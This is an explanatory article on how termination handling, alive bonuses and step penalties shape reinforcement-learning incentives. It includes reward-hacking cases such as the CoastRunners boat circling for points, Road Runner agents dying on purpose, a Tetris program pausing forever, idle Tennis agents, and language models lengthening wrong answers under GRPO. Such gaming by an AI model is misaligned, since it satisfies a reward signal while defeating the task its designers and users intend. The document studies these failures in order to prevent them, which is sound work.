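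The same question arises with physical robots. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car to drive on a track. When the car hits a wall, a fixed controller backs it away and driving resumes. Most earlier systems set the termination flag d to 1 at each crash, which discards the reward the car earns after recovering. Honda and colleagues call this a *hidden collision penalty* because it does not appear in the reward. The penalty is larger when the car recovers faster, because more future reward is discarded.

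Their method treats the crash and recovery as one long step and discounts future rewards by the time recovery takes. Recovery took 38 steps on average in their simulation, so with γ = 0.99 a crash removes about 32% of the later value, compared with all of it under the usual label. On one simulated track, a car trained with the new method crashed in 3% of test runs, compared with 70% for a car trained with d = 1 at crashes. A third version treated recovery as a single step, so crashes barely reduced the return beyond the explicit penalty, and the car crashed every time.

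The car with the harshest implicit penalty crashed more than the car with a milder one. The researchers traced this to the first car's network, which smoothed out the sudden drop in value just before a wall instead of learning it. The new method's improvement didn't come from the label alone. The method also subtracts the average reward to stabilise learning, and without that step its average return was no better than with the usual label. With a different learning algorithm, the method improved results on two simulated tracks and worsened them on a third.

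### When a person ends the episode

A passenger who dislikes a self-driving car's manoeuvres may stop the ride. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled this as a *Termination Markov Decision Process*. Each action has a hidden cost to the observer, and the costs build up to a total C. At each step the observer ends the episode with probability

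ρ(C − b) = 1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where b measures patience. With b = 3, the chance of a stop is about 5% per step at first and 50% once the costs reach 3. After a stop, the agent gets zero reward. It never sees the costs and has to infer them from when the observer stops the ride and when the observer lets it continue.

A fixed discount factor acts like a constant chance of death on every step. Here that chance depends on what the agent has done, so Tennenholtz and colleagues use the estimated probability of surviving the step, 1 − ρ(C − b), as a discount factor that changes during the ride. In a driving game that rewarded overtaking, a simulated passenger disliked the car picking up coins. Their agent scored 8.7, against 5.3 for a standard learner and 5.9 for one with a fixed penalty for being stopped. Without the changing discount, their agent scored 6.9. They also asked five people to mark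 where they would stop the car, and trained a model on the 512 resulting stops to act as the passenger. With this passenger, their agent scored 8.3 and the standard learner 4.9.

They argue that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned goals, since a longer ride leaves more time to earn reward. This holds in their model because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If rewards were negative, the agent would do better to annoy the passenger until the ride stopped.

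Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, made the opposite choice for a human's emergency stop and labelled it truncation. They adjust an existing policy so that it triggers fewer stops while staying close to its original behaviour. Each stop carries a penalty of 1. In a test with a simulated lunar lander, they removed that penalty but set d to 1 at each stop. The policy should have stayed as it was, but it still learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. Losing all future value after a stop had outweighed the incentive to stay close to the original policy. They therefore use a target of −1 + γV(s′), which penalises the stop but still includes the value of what follows.

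The flag can also take values between 0 and 1. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), breaking a safety rule multiplies the value of the future by e^(−λx), where x is the size of the violation and λ sets the severity. With λ = 1, a violation of 0.7 roughly halves that value. The simulation continues, so the agent keeps gathering experience after a violation. Like a full ending, this partial ending deters the agent only if the future has a positive value.

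### Making every ending look worse

Kobayashi's proposal to underestimate the value of endings, which rescued the double pendulum with negative rewards, changes the target itself. At an ending, the learner keeps the bootstrapped term and subtracts a penalty:

r + γV(s′) − U

The penalty U grows with the gap between V(s′) and V(s) and with the gap between V(s) and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the latest reward forever. At the default setting with γ = 0.99, U is about an eighth of the sum of the two gaps. If a robot has settled into a steady state, both gaps are near zero, and so is the penalty. A sudden failure usually produces larger gaps and a larger penalty.

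The clearest result came from a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, that had to swing with all its joints moving together. Every reward was negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than one ampere. Kobayashi ran three trials with each of three value targets. When the value after an ending was set to zero, as is usual, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. With bootstrapping and no penalty, it kept failing, since neither the reward nor the target discouraged high current. With the penalty added, it learned to swing and kept the current down.

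The simulation results were more mixed. On the pendulum task with negative rewards, plain bootstrapping alone scored 6,443 with one of the two algorithms, achieving most of the penalty's improvement, but only 61 with the other. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, episodes end only when time runs out, so plain bootstrapping is the correct treatment. With positive rewards, it scored −6.1 with the first algorithm, compared with −7.2 for the penalty and −15.2 for the usual value of zero.

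Besides making success look worse, the method relies on a formula that is partly guesswork, and it adds a setting that the designer may have to tune. Kobayashi suggests that different kinds of ending may need different treatment, in which case the designer again has to decide which endings count as failures.

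## Alive bonuses and step penalties in practice

Designers usually adjust the rewards rather than the termination flag. They can add an *alive bonus*, a positive reward for every step on which the episode continues, or a *step penalty*, a negative reward for each such step. Alive bonuses are common for robots that must balance, and step penalties are common for tasks the agent should finish quickly. Either can backfire, sometimes so badly that the agent ignores the task.

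### Paying robots to stay upright

Gymnasium's walker earns 1 per step for being upright. Farama's *Hopper*, a documentation page from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, describes a one-legged robot with the same reward formula. The robot in Farama's *Humanoid* has arms and legs, moves in three dimensions and gets a much larger bonus.

| Robot | Reward per step | The episode continues while |
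|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 + speed − 0.001 × effort | the torso is above 0.7 m and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, and the other state values stay within ±100 |
| Walker2D | 1 + speed − 0.001 × effort | the torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 m and tilts by less than 1 radian |
| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25 × speed − 0.1 × effort − a small penalty for hard contacts | the torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 m |

Speed is in metres per second, and effort is the sum of the squared torques. The tilt limits differ a lot. A hopper that leans 12 degrees has failed, while the humanoid can lean to any angle as long as its torso stays high enough.

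Without the bonus, a robot that stands still earns a slightly negative reward, because it is penalized for the effort of holding itself up. By the sign rule, it would do better to fall over and end the episode. A robot that can already walk has an incentive to stay up, since a fall ends its reward for speed, but a robot early in training can't walk yet and so lacks that incentive.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a version of the walker from another simulator, PyBullet. Test scores excluded the bonus, and agents trained with a bonus of 1 clearly scored best. Without a bonus, even a basic walking gait was too hard to discover, and when the bonus was too large, the agent collected it and neglected the other rewards.

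*HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move by learning from human motion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

### Why standing still can win

A hopper or walker that stands still for all 1,000 steps of an episode scores about 1,000, and a humanoid scores about 5,000. Gymnasium's target score for the hopper is 3,800, so standing still earns more than a quarter of it. The humanoid would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from its speed as from its alive bonus.

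Whether walking is worth the risk depends on how often the robot falls. Suppose a robot that stands still never falls, so its return is c/(1 − γ), where c is the bonus. If it walks, it earns an extra wv per step, where v is its speed and w is the weight on speed, but it falls with probability p on each step. Walking is then worth (c + wv)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which beats standing only if

wv > cpγ/(1 − γ)

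With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 99cp. A walker moving at 1 metre per second therefore has to fall less than once in 99 steps for walking to earn more reward than standing still, or less than once in 495 steps if the bonus is 5 instead of 1. The humanoid at the same speed has to fall less than once in 396 steps, or about six simulated seconds. Agents early in training fall much more often than that. An agent that responds by standing still gets no practice at walking, so its risk of falling when it walks never decreases.

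A stronger task reward can help when penalties make an agent too cautious to make progress. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trained a legged robot with rewards for following a commanded velocity and penalties for behaviour that leads to termination. Without an extra reward for speed, the robot moved too cautiously and never crossed the terrain, so the paper added a bonus for any forward speed close enough to the command.

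The same paper made one of its termination conditions probabilistic. When the robot tilts by more than 63 degrees, the episode ends with probability 0.01 on each step, which gives the robot an average of 100 steps to recover. With γ = 0.99, that risk roughly halves the value of future rewards for a robot that stays tilted. Ending the episode immediately would remove all of that value and any chance to practise getting back up.

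### Income that stops at the finish line

None of Gymnasium's three robots has a goal that ends the episode, so an alive bonus can at worst make them stand still. In a task where success ends the episode, the bonus rewards the agent for not succeeding. With a bonus of 5 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that can safely continue should finish only if the reward for finishing exceeds 500.

Any reward that the agent can collect repeatedly has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, timing each lap to hit three targets just after they reappeared. Although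 it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. With a potential-based reward, the boat would have gained nothing by circling, as with the bicycle in Klassen's example. The boat had learned the game's scoring correctly, so more training would only have made it better at circling.

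An agent can also learn to die in order to collect more reward. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and gets points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017) describes agents that learned to kill themselves at a precise moment on the first level. Dying let them repeat part of that level, where they scored more than they could on the second, which takes a long time to master. This is consistent with the sign rule, because an agent that loses a life can keep collecting rewards as long as it has lives left. A skilled player would score more by moving on, but an agent that keeps returning to the first level gets little practice on the second.

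### Charging for time

A step penalty discourages this kind of delay. In the classic *MountainCar* exercise, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches a flag at the top. The car can't crash, and apart from an outside time limit, reaching the flag is the only way to end the episode. A car that takes 110 steps scores −110 and one that takes 150 scores −150, so the agent maximises its return by reaching the flag as quickly as possible, which is what the designer wants.

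The penalty can also help with exploration. If the learner's value estimates all start at zero, every step lowers the estimate for the places it has tried, so the places it hasn't tried look better by comparison.

MountainCar works because its only exit is success. Adding a cliff that the car could drive off would give it a second and probably quicker way to stop the penalties. A game that spread widely on the Chinese web had exactly this kind of second exit. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations, its designers trained a wolf to catch sheep with three rewards:

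- +10 for catching a sheep
- −1 for running into a rock
- −0.1 for each second without a catch

After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to run into a rock because the penalty was smaller than for a chase that ended without a catch. Many people who shared the story related it to their own burnout, and compared the wolf to workers who give up on promotions they will never get.

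The arithmetic supports the wolf in some circumstances. Take one step per second and γ = 0.99, and suppose it chases for T steps and catches the sheep on the next one. Its return is

−0.1 × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + 10γ^T = 20γ^T − 10

Crashing at once gives a return of −1. With discounting, the chase returns −0.96 if it takes 79 steps and −1.05 if it takes 80, so crashing gives a higher return if the chase takes 80 steps or more. Without discounting, crashing is better only if the chase takes more than 110 steps, because the distant prize keeps its full value.

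For a wolf that never catches anything, the limit is much lower, because eleven steps of chasing lose more reward than a crash. Most wolves fall somewhere in between. Suppose a round lasts 30 seconds, the wolf can only make its catch at the very end, and there is no discounting. A chase then loses 3 in step penalties and gains 10 if it succeeds, so it beats crashing only if the wolf succeeds more than 20% of the time. A beginner can therefore do better by crashing, even when an expert with the same rewards would do better by hunting.

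Many commenters blamed the rewards for the wolf's crashes into rocks, while Sdust, one of the designers, blamed too little training. With more training, the wolf did eventually learn to catch sheep. If a skilled wolf could catch sheep quickly, the rewards favoured hunting over crashing, and the crashes were a stage that the learner got stuck in. But the rewards made that stage hard to leave, since a wolf that has run into a rock learns nothing more about sheep in that round. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour remained the best strategy under the rewards however skilled the agent became.

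### How large a crash penalty has to be

The obvious fix is to make the crash more expensive. Let the step penalty be c, the prize b and the crash penalty P. Crashing at once is worse than a chase of T steps if

P > c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) − γ^T b

With the wolf's numbers, the crash penalty P has to exceed 1.05 for a chase of 80 steps and 7.3 for one of 200. As T grows, the right-hand side approaches c/(1 − γ), which is 10, so a penalty above 10 makes crashing worse than any chase, including one that never succeeds. If γ rises to 0.999, this threshold rises to 100. Without discounting, no penalty is large enough for every chase unless something else limits the episode's length. If the task itself includes a limit of N steps, a penalty of cN is enough.

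A penalty that is much larger than necessary makes the agent too cautious. Suppose a chase takes 20 steps and ends in either a catch or an accidental crash. If the wolf instead stays away from the rocks, it never catches anything and gets a return of −10. With a crash penalty of 11, chasing is better unless the risk of crashing is above 95%, but with a penalty of 100, it is better only if the risk is below about 18%. A designer who picks a huge penalty to be safe may therefore get a wolf that never hunts, or one that pauses the game if it can.

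When the rewards after a death are positive, as in Road Runner, the penalty has to outweigh everything the agent could gain by dying. Saunders and colleagues penalised agents for dying in Road Runner and for entering a forbidden part of the screen in Pong. They set the penalty above the best total score their agents had reached, by 15,000 points in Road Runner and 46 in Pong, so that no gain could justify a violation. The penalised agents committed far fewer violations than unpenalised ones, but the rate didn't seem to be falling to zero in either game. The Road Runner agent also sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly and incurred the penalty repeatedly.

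Some software can't represent a penalty of the right size. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used a version of DQN, the Atari learner, that converts every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe can't exceed the reward for a single hit. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), on legged robots that retreat from collapsing ground, limits the reward for any one step to between −50 and 50, which allows larger penalties. Its penalty for a fall is 4. Tracking the commanded forward speed perfectly earns up to 2 per second, so a fall cancels the reward from about two seconds of perfect tracking.

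That paper's software multiplies every reward term by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, so that changing the step length doesn't change the total earned per second. But a fall happens on a single step, so this would shrink a fall penalty of 4 to 0.08. The paper divides the fall term by 0.02 beforehand to cancel the multiplication.

Recent papers still set the termination penalty in different ways. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains walking robots including the humanoids G1 and H1, applies a large negative constant to any ending that counts as a failure. *AGILE* (2026), a training system for humanoid robots, instead derives the penalty from the learner's own value estimates, much as Kobayashi proposed. It compared this with a hand-tuned penalty for teaching the Booster T1 robot to stand up, with five training runs for each. With the value-based penalty, more episodes lasted until the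 time limit instead of ending in failure, and results varied much less between runs. The same setting also worked on all of the system's other tasks, whereas a fixed penalty needed tuning for each one. This fits the formula for P, in which the size needed depends on the step rewards, the discount and the time the task takes.

### Cancelling the step penalty

Designers can also leave the crash penalty at −1 and add an alive bonus to offset the step penalty. If the bonus is a per step, the wolf's net reward for each step of chasing is a − 0.1. With γ = 0.99, an endless chase is then worth 100(a − 0.1). This has to be above −1, or a wolf that can't catch anything will still prefer to crash. It also has to be below 10, or the wolf will do better to follow the sheep forever without catching it. The bonus therefore has to fall in the narrow range between 0.09 and 0.2.

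At γ = 0.999, the range is only 0.099 to 0.11. A bonus of 0.15, which would work with the first discount factor, would then produce a wolf that never eats.

Another approach changes how the agent is trained and leaves its rewards alone. *AGILE* supports a humanoid robot with a virtual harness early in training and gradually removes it over the first 2,000 rounds. Training on the Unitree G1 robot starts with a phase in which total rewards are negative, which gives the robot an incentive to fall early. With the harness, the robot got out of that phase faster and reached a higher final reward in five repetitions. Because the harness is gone by the end of training, it can't change which policy is best, as a bonus can.

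### Setting a floor at zero

Another method is to replace any negative total reward for a step with zero. *legged_gym*, a widely used codebase for training walking robots, has an option to do this, as does LeggedGym-Ex, a framework that builds on it and keeps most of its conventions. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* page shows that the code applies this floor after multiplying each reward term by its weight and adding the results. In LeggedGym-Ex's default settings, listed in *legged_robot_config.py*, the floor is on, the weight of the termination penalty is zero and γ is 0.99.

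By the sign rule, a robot whose reward is never negative can't gain by falling, even without a fall penalty. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses this design for the Go1, a four-legged robot. It keeps each step's reward from dropping below zero, sets the optional fall penalty to zero in all of the main experiments, and gives no reward for the step that ends in a fall. In two other simulated tasks in the same paper, the final step's reward includes a penalty of 1 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and a bonus of 1, minus some penalties, for Ant, a four-legged robot. These differences are small compared with the reward a robot loses by falling.

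The floor also removes information from the reward. In the wolf game, the chasing steps and the crash would all give zero, leaving the +10 for catching a sheep as the only nonzero reward. Crashing would no longer score better than hunting, but a wolf that had never caught a sheep would have no reason to avoid the rocks. Walking robots have the same problem at the start of training if penalties for jerky movement outweigh the positive rewards. The robot then receives zero at every step, whether it struggles to stay up or falls over.

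Later in training, the floor cancels some of the penalties for bad behaviour. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for following commands and has to make a movement that incurs 3 in penalties. If it spreads the movement evenly over three steps, each step totals 0. If it does everything in one violent jerk, the steps total 1, −2 and 1, but the floor raises the −2 to 0 and the robot receives 2. The floor therefore rewards the jerky movement that the penalty was meant to discourage. A crash penalty can disappear in the same way unless the code adds it after applying the floor.

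### Making every term positive

Penalties cause a related problem in robots that learn their limits through termination. *CaT* (2024) proposed treating a constraint violation as a possible end to the episode. This was partly because reward functions for legged robots often have a dozen terms, which take a lot of work to tune and still don't guarantee that the robot respects every limit. A violation sets a termination probability δ, and the learner multiplies that step's reward by 1 − δ.

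*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this multiplication shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A robot that breaks a limit gets any advantage that comes from breaking it, along with smaller penalties for power use and sudden movements. At δ = 1, those penalties vanish, and the robot has no incentive to waste less power.

The effect of a violation depends on the sign of the total reward. If a step has a task reward of 1 and penalties of −0.6, a violation with δ = 0.5 cuts the total from 0.4 to 0.2, so the robot is still worse off. If the task reward is only 0.2, the total is −0.4 and the violation raises it to −0.2, so the constraint encourages the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

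The lunar robot's designers therefore require every reward term to be zero or more. For example, the robot gets a limited reward for using little power instead of a penalty for using it. A violation reduces one of these rewards, whatever else happens on that step. Unlike a floor on the total reward, this method preserves the difference between slightly and extremely wasteful movement.

However, the new terms behave like an alive bonus. A robot that stands still uses little power and makes no sudden movements, so it earns close to the full amount from them on every step. As with the walker and the humanoid, the designer has to keep these terms small compared with the task reward.

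### Dangers that the network forgets

All these calculations assume that the agent can accurately estimate how much reward it loses by crashing. A neural network learns this from examples of crashes, and an agent that gets good at avoiding crashes stops producing those examples. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argued that some learners will therefore keep repeating their worst mistakes. DQN trains on a memory of recent steps. Once the last crash drops out of that memory, nothing keeps the network's value estimates for dangerous states low, and they can drift upwards until the agent enters one of those states again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it drops out of the memory along with the crash. Keeping every past step only slows the process, since crashes become an ever smaller share of the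 data.

In the game *Adventure Seeker*, a player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's position, and going past either end means a fatal fall. The best policy is to go right below a certain position and left above it. DQN quickly found a good policy and stopped falling, but with further training it drifted into always going right and fell off again. In *Cart-Pole*, where the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, DQN settled into a steady rate of failures. The incentive was correct in both games, since every step gave a positive reward and death ended the rewards.

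Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, is a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states leading up to it in a separate memory. It trains the second network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so old catastrophes stay in the training data. The program subtracts the estimated probability, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the main learner's target.

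With λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a version that predicted danger five steps ahead survived for millions of steps in some runs but failed repeatedly in others, because the warning often came too late to save the pole. Predicting danger 20 steps ahead worked better. Training DQN more often on its past catastrophes did not improve on standard DQN.

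The results on Atari games were less consistent. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three games tested, and in Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest they died about as often as agents without it, perhaps because the game offers enough points to make some deaths worthwhile.

The fear penalty can also keep an agent away from places it should go. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss, assuming a perfectly accurate fear network and rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends a fraction ε of its time near danger, the penalty reduces the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With the same λ, if the best policy is near danger more than 2.5% of the time, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and so guarantees nothing. The method suits tasks in which a good agent can stay well away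 from danger, so it may not suit a robot that has to work near a ledge.

The Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues helps distinguish forgetting from random exploration. A program blocked their agent whenever it tried to enter the forbidden area and penalized each attempt. The agent mastered the game but still tried to enter the area about once every hundred episodes. The researchers then varied whether the agent sampled actions from its learned probabilities or always took the most likely one, and whether it kept learning.

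| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Picks actions at random | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Always takes the likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the network was still changing. In the agent that kept learning, the probability of a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and three in ten, long after the agent had mastered the game. Freezing the network stopped the drift, but the frozen agent could no longer adapt.

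Training that keeps exposing agents to danger should also make forgetting less likely. By default, LeggedGym-Ex trains 4,096 simulated robots at once and gives them a random push every 15 seconds, changing their speed by up to one metre per second. The pushes make the policy more robust and keep near-falls in the training data after the robots have learned to walk.

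## Putting off a bad ending by pausing, stalling or writing longer

Some agents delay the end of an episode even though the delay earns them nothing, unlike a walker that stays upright to collect an alive bonus. This usually happens when the terminal reward is negative and each step carries little or no penalty. The agent can't win, or hasn't learned how to, but it can postpone the loss. The wolf, by contrast, crashed because every extra step was penalized.

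### What a delay is worth

In a game where losing gives a reward of −1 and no other step gives any reward, losing now is worth −1 and losing k steps later is worth −γ^k, because discounting shrinks distant losses as well as distant gains. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps reduces the loss to 0.37, and 500 steps reduces it to less than 0.01. If the game has a pause button, the agent can pause forever and get 0, the best possible result for an agent that is bound to lose.

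A small step penalty reverses this. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, pausing forever is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5, while losing at once is worth −1. Losing after k steps is worth −5 + 4γ^k, which falls from −1 towards −5 as k grows. The agent should pause forever if the penalty is below 0.01 and lose immediately if it is above, because delaying a loss of 1 by one step reduces it to 0.99.

Without discounting, a loss costs 1 whenever it comes, so a delay gains nothing unless it lasts forever.

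Most games also offer some chance of winning. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, the agent wins with probability p, and the game is short enough to ignore discounting. Playing is worth 2p − 1 and stalling is worth 0, so an agent that wins less than half the time is better off stalling. A step penalty of 0.001 makes stalling worth −0.1, so the agent should play if it wins more than 45% of the time. With a penalty of 0.01 or more, stalling is no better than a certain loss.

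Removing the penalty for losing would distinguish stalling to put off a loss from survival bias. The stalling agent would no longer benefit from stalling, while the boat in CoastRunners would keep circling for points.

### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) described a program that paused Tetris just before losing. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the program was real. It played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console whose 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory hold facts such as the player's score, position and remaining lives.

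The program was not given the rules and ignored the picture on the screen. Murphy recorded himself playing each game briefly, and the program searched the recording for bytes that tended to go up. A single byte can be misleading. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the level number drops from 4 back to 1 when the player reaches a new world. The program therefore compared several bytes in order, the way words are alphabetized letter by letter, so that a higher world counted as progress whatever the level. It generated many of these orderings and gave more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the recording.

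The program chose its moves by searching ahead. It ran the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore its exact state, so it could try a series of button presses, check how the memory changed, and go back. It kept 40 candidate futures of up to 800 frames, or about 13 seconds. At each turn it committed to the ten frames of button presses that led to the most progress across those futures.

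Murphy's program played Super Mario Bros. well and Tetris badly. Placing a piece in Tetris earns a few points, so the program piled pieces up quickly, placed them worse than random play would, and never completed a line. When the next piece was about to end the game, it pressed Start to pause and never resumed. Start was among its options because Murphy had pressed it in his recording to get through the menus.

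The program paused because, among the futures it evaluated, those in which the game was paused scored better than those in which it ended. It was not a reinforcement learner, since it had no terminal reward or discount factor and didn't learn a policy from repeated games.

Pausing may also have scored as progress. The program paused in another game, Bubble Bobble, and Murphy suggested that some bytes, such as the one tracking the position in the music, kept rising during the pause. In an earlier version, the candidate futures had sometimes all become sequences with no button presses for the same reason, until Murphy limited how much weight any one sequence could have. If such counters also ran while Tetris was paused, they acted as a small alive bonus, and the Tetris pause was not purely an example of postponement.

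Pausing helped in Bubble Bobble. With one life left, the program paused for about a thousand frames while it tried out new futures. When it found a good one, it resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris, waiting couldn't produce a better position because the stack was already at the top of the screen.

### Tennis without a serve

Reinforcement learners can stall in the Atari game Tennis by never serving. According to Farama Foundation's *Tennis*, a documentation page for the single-player version, the agent has to press the fire button to start each point. Until it does, its reward stays at zero. An agent early in training loses most of the points it plays against the computer opponent, so it scores higher by not serving.

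Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, reported that agents learn to do nothing in Tennis and in Pitfall, a jungle adventure game, where random exploration brings far more negative reward than positive. The Atari benchmark's creators had allowed for a time limit so that every game would end, but Toromanoff and colleagues say that agents still learn to do nothing with the limit in place. Running out the clock scores 0, which is still better than losing. They proposed ending an episode after five minutes without any reward. That saves computing time when a game is stuck, but an agent that never serves in Tennis still scores 0.

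Agents don't always get stuck this way. The leaderboard *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Tennis* lists scores of 23.1 for an agent from 2017, 23.9 for one from 2018 and 24 for one from 2022. A score of 24 matches a set won without losing a point. Once an agent wins more than half its points, serving is worth more than waiting. But reaching that level is hard for an agent that has stopped serving because, like the walker that stands still, it gets no practice.

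A two-player version removes the incentive to wait. According to the Farama Foundation's *Tennis* page, the server receives a reward of −1 for every three seconds without a serve, to prevent endless stalling. Long rallies aren't penalised, so the rule doesn't encourage players to lose points quickly, as a penalty on every step might. The opponent gains nothing when the server is penalised, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

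### Other reasons for idling

An agent may also do nothing because it has misread the situation. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, describes how the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL started a game, took the absence of enemies and obstacles on the first screen to mean that the game was over, and waited. A different penalty for losing would not have corrected this mistake.

Other agents draw out a game because it earns them more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of unexpected behaviour from the researchers involved. In StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemy. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. The hiders in a hide-and-seek experiment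 came closer to postponing a bad ending, because they were putting off being found. The playing area originally had no edges, and they learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever. However, they were also earning reward for staying hidden.

Agents that work on a computer can add useless steps too. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents that type commands, and penalises them when they sleep, do nothing, print fixed text or repeat earlier work without changing anything. It also penalises turns that contain only reasoning, apart from the last. Here again, the motive for adding steps is to collect extra reward, which the penalties are meant to prevent. Like the serve timer, they apply only to idle steps, so an agent doing useful work has no added reason to quit early. The rules never give a positive reward, because agents might then find ways to exploit them.

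### The token that ends an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token or uses up its token budget. Until the budget runs out, the model can prolong the episode by choosing any other token.

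For mathematics questions, a program typically checks the final answer and gives one reward at the end. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response with no answer in the required format. They note that the discount factor γ is usually 1 in this kind of training. A wrong answer therefore scores −0.5 whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000, so delaying it doesn't improve the score, and a model that uses up its token budget without answering scores −1.

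Answers nevertheless often get longer during training. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose responses grew steadily longer as it trained. Many researchers thought this showed that the model was learning skills such as checking its own work. Liu and colleagues argued that part of the growth may come from a flaw in the training formula.

### Dividing by length

This kind of training uses a *policy gradient*. The model writes several answers, and the training program makes the tokens in better answers more likely and those in worse answers less likely. The *advantage* of an answer measures how much better or worse it scored than expected, and sets the direction and size of the change.

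R1-Zero's training method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), compares a group of answers to the same question. An answer with reward R has an advantage of

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

All tokens in the answer share this advantage, A. GRPO then averages over the answer's tokens, so each token's contribution to the update is proportional to A divided by the answer's length.

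Suppose a group has eight answers, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The advantages are 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. After dividing by length, the push on each token is:

| | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

Training reinforces the tokens of a right answer more strongly when the answer is short, and suppresses the tokens of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Right answers therefore tend to get shorter and wrong ones longer.

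Liu and colleagues went back to the objective, the average reward, to check whether the division belongs there. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the average reward is the average of

(R − baseline) × Σ ∇ log π(token)

where π(token) is the probability the model gave to each token. The baseline, such as the group mean, makes the estimate less noisy. The formula has a sum over tokens and no division by their number.

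A tiny example makes the effect of the division visible. Suppose a model either stops after one token, with probability q, or writes a second token and then stops. Both answers are wrong and score −1, so every value of q is equally good. The learner changes q in proportion to the reward times the derivative of the log-probability of what the model did. That derivative is 1/q for stopping and −1/(1 − q) for continuing. With no baseline, the average push on q is

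q × (−1) × 1/q + (1 − q) × (−1) × (−1/(1 − q)) = −1 + 1 = 0

Dividing by length creates a preference about length that the objective doesn't contain. The second term halves because that answer has two tokens, so the average push becomes −1 + ½ = −½. Training then lowers q, and the model writes the longer answer more often. If both answers score +1 instead, the push is +½ and the model writes the shorter one more often.

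The same flaw exists in code for an older method, *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO). Liu and colleagues write its formula as a sum over tokens, but all five open-source implementations they examined divided by the length of the response. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Dividing by the length is harmless there because programs usually pack the text into blocks of a fixed length.

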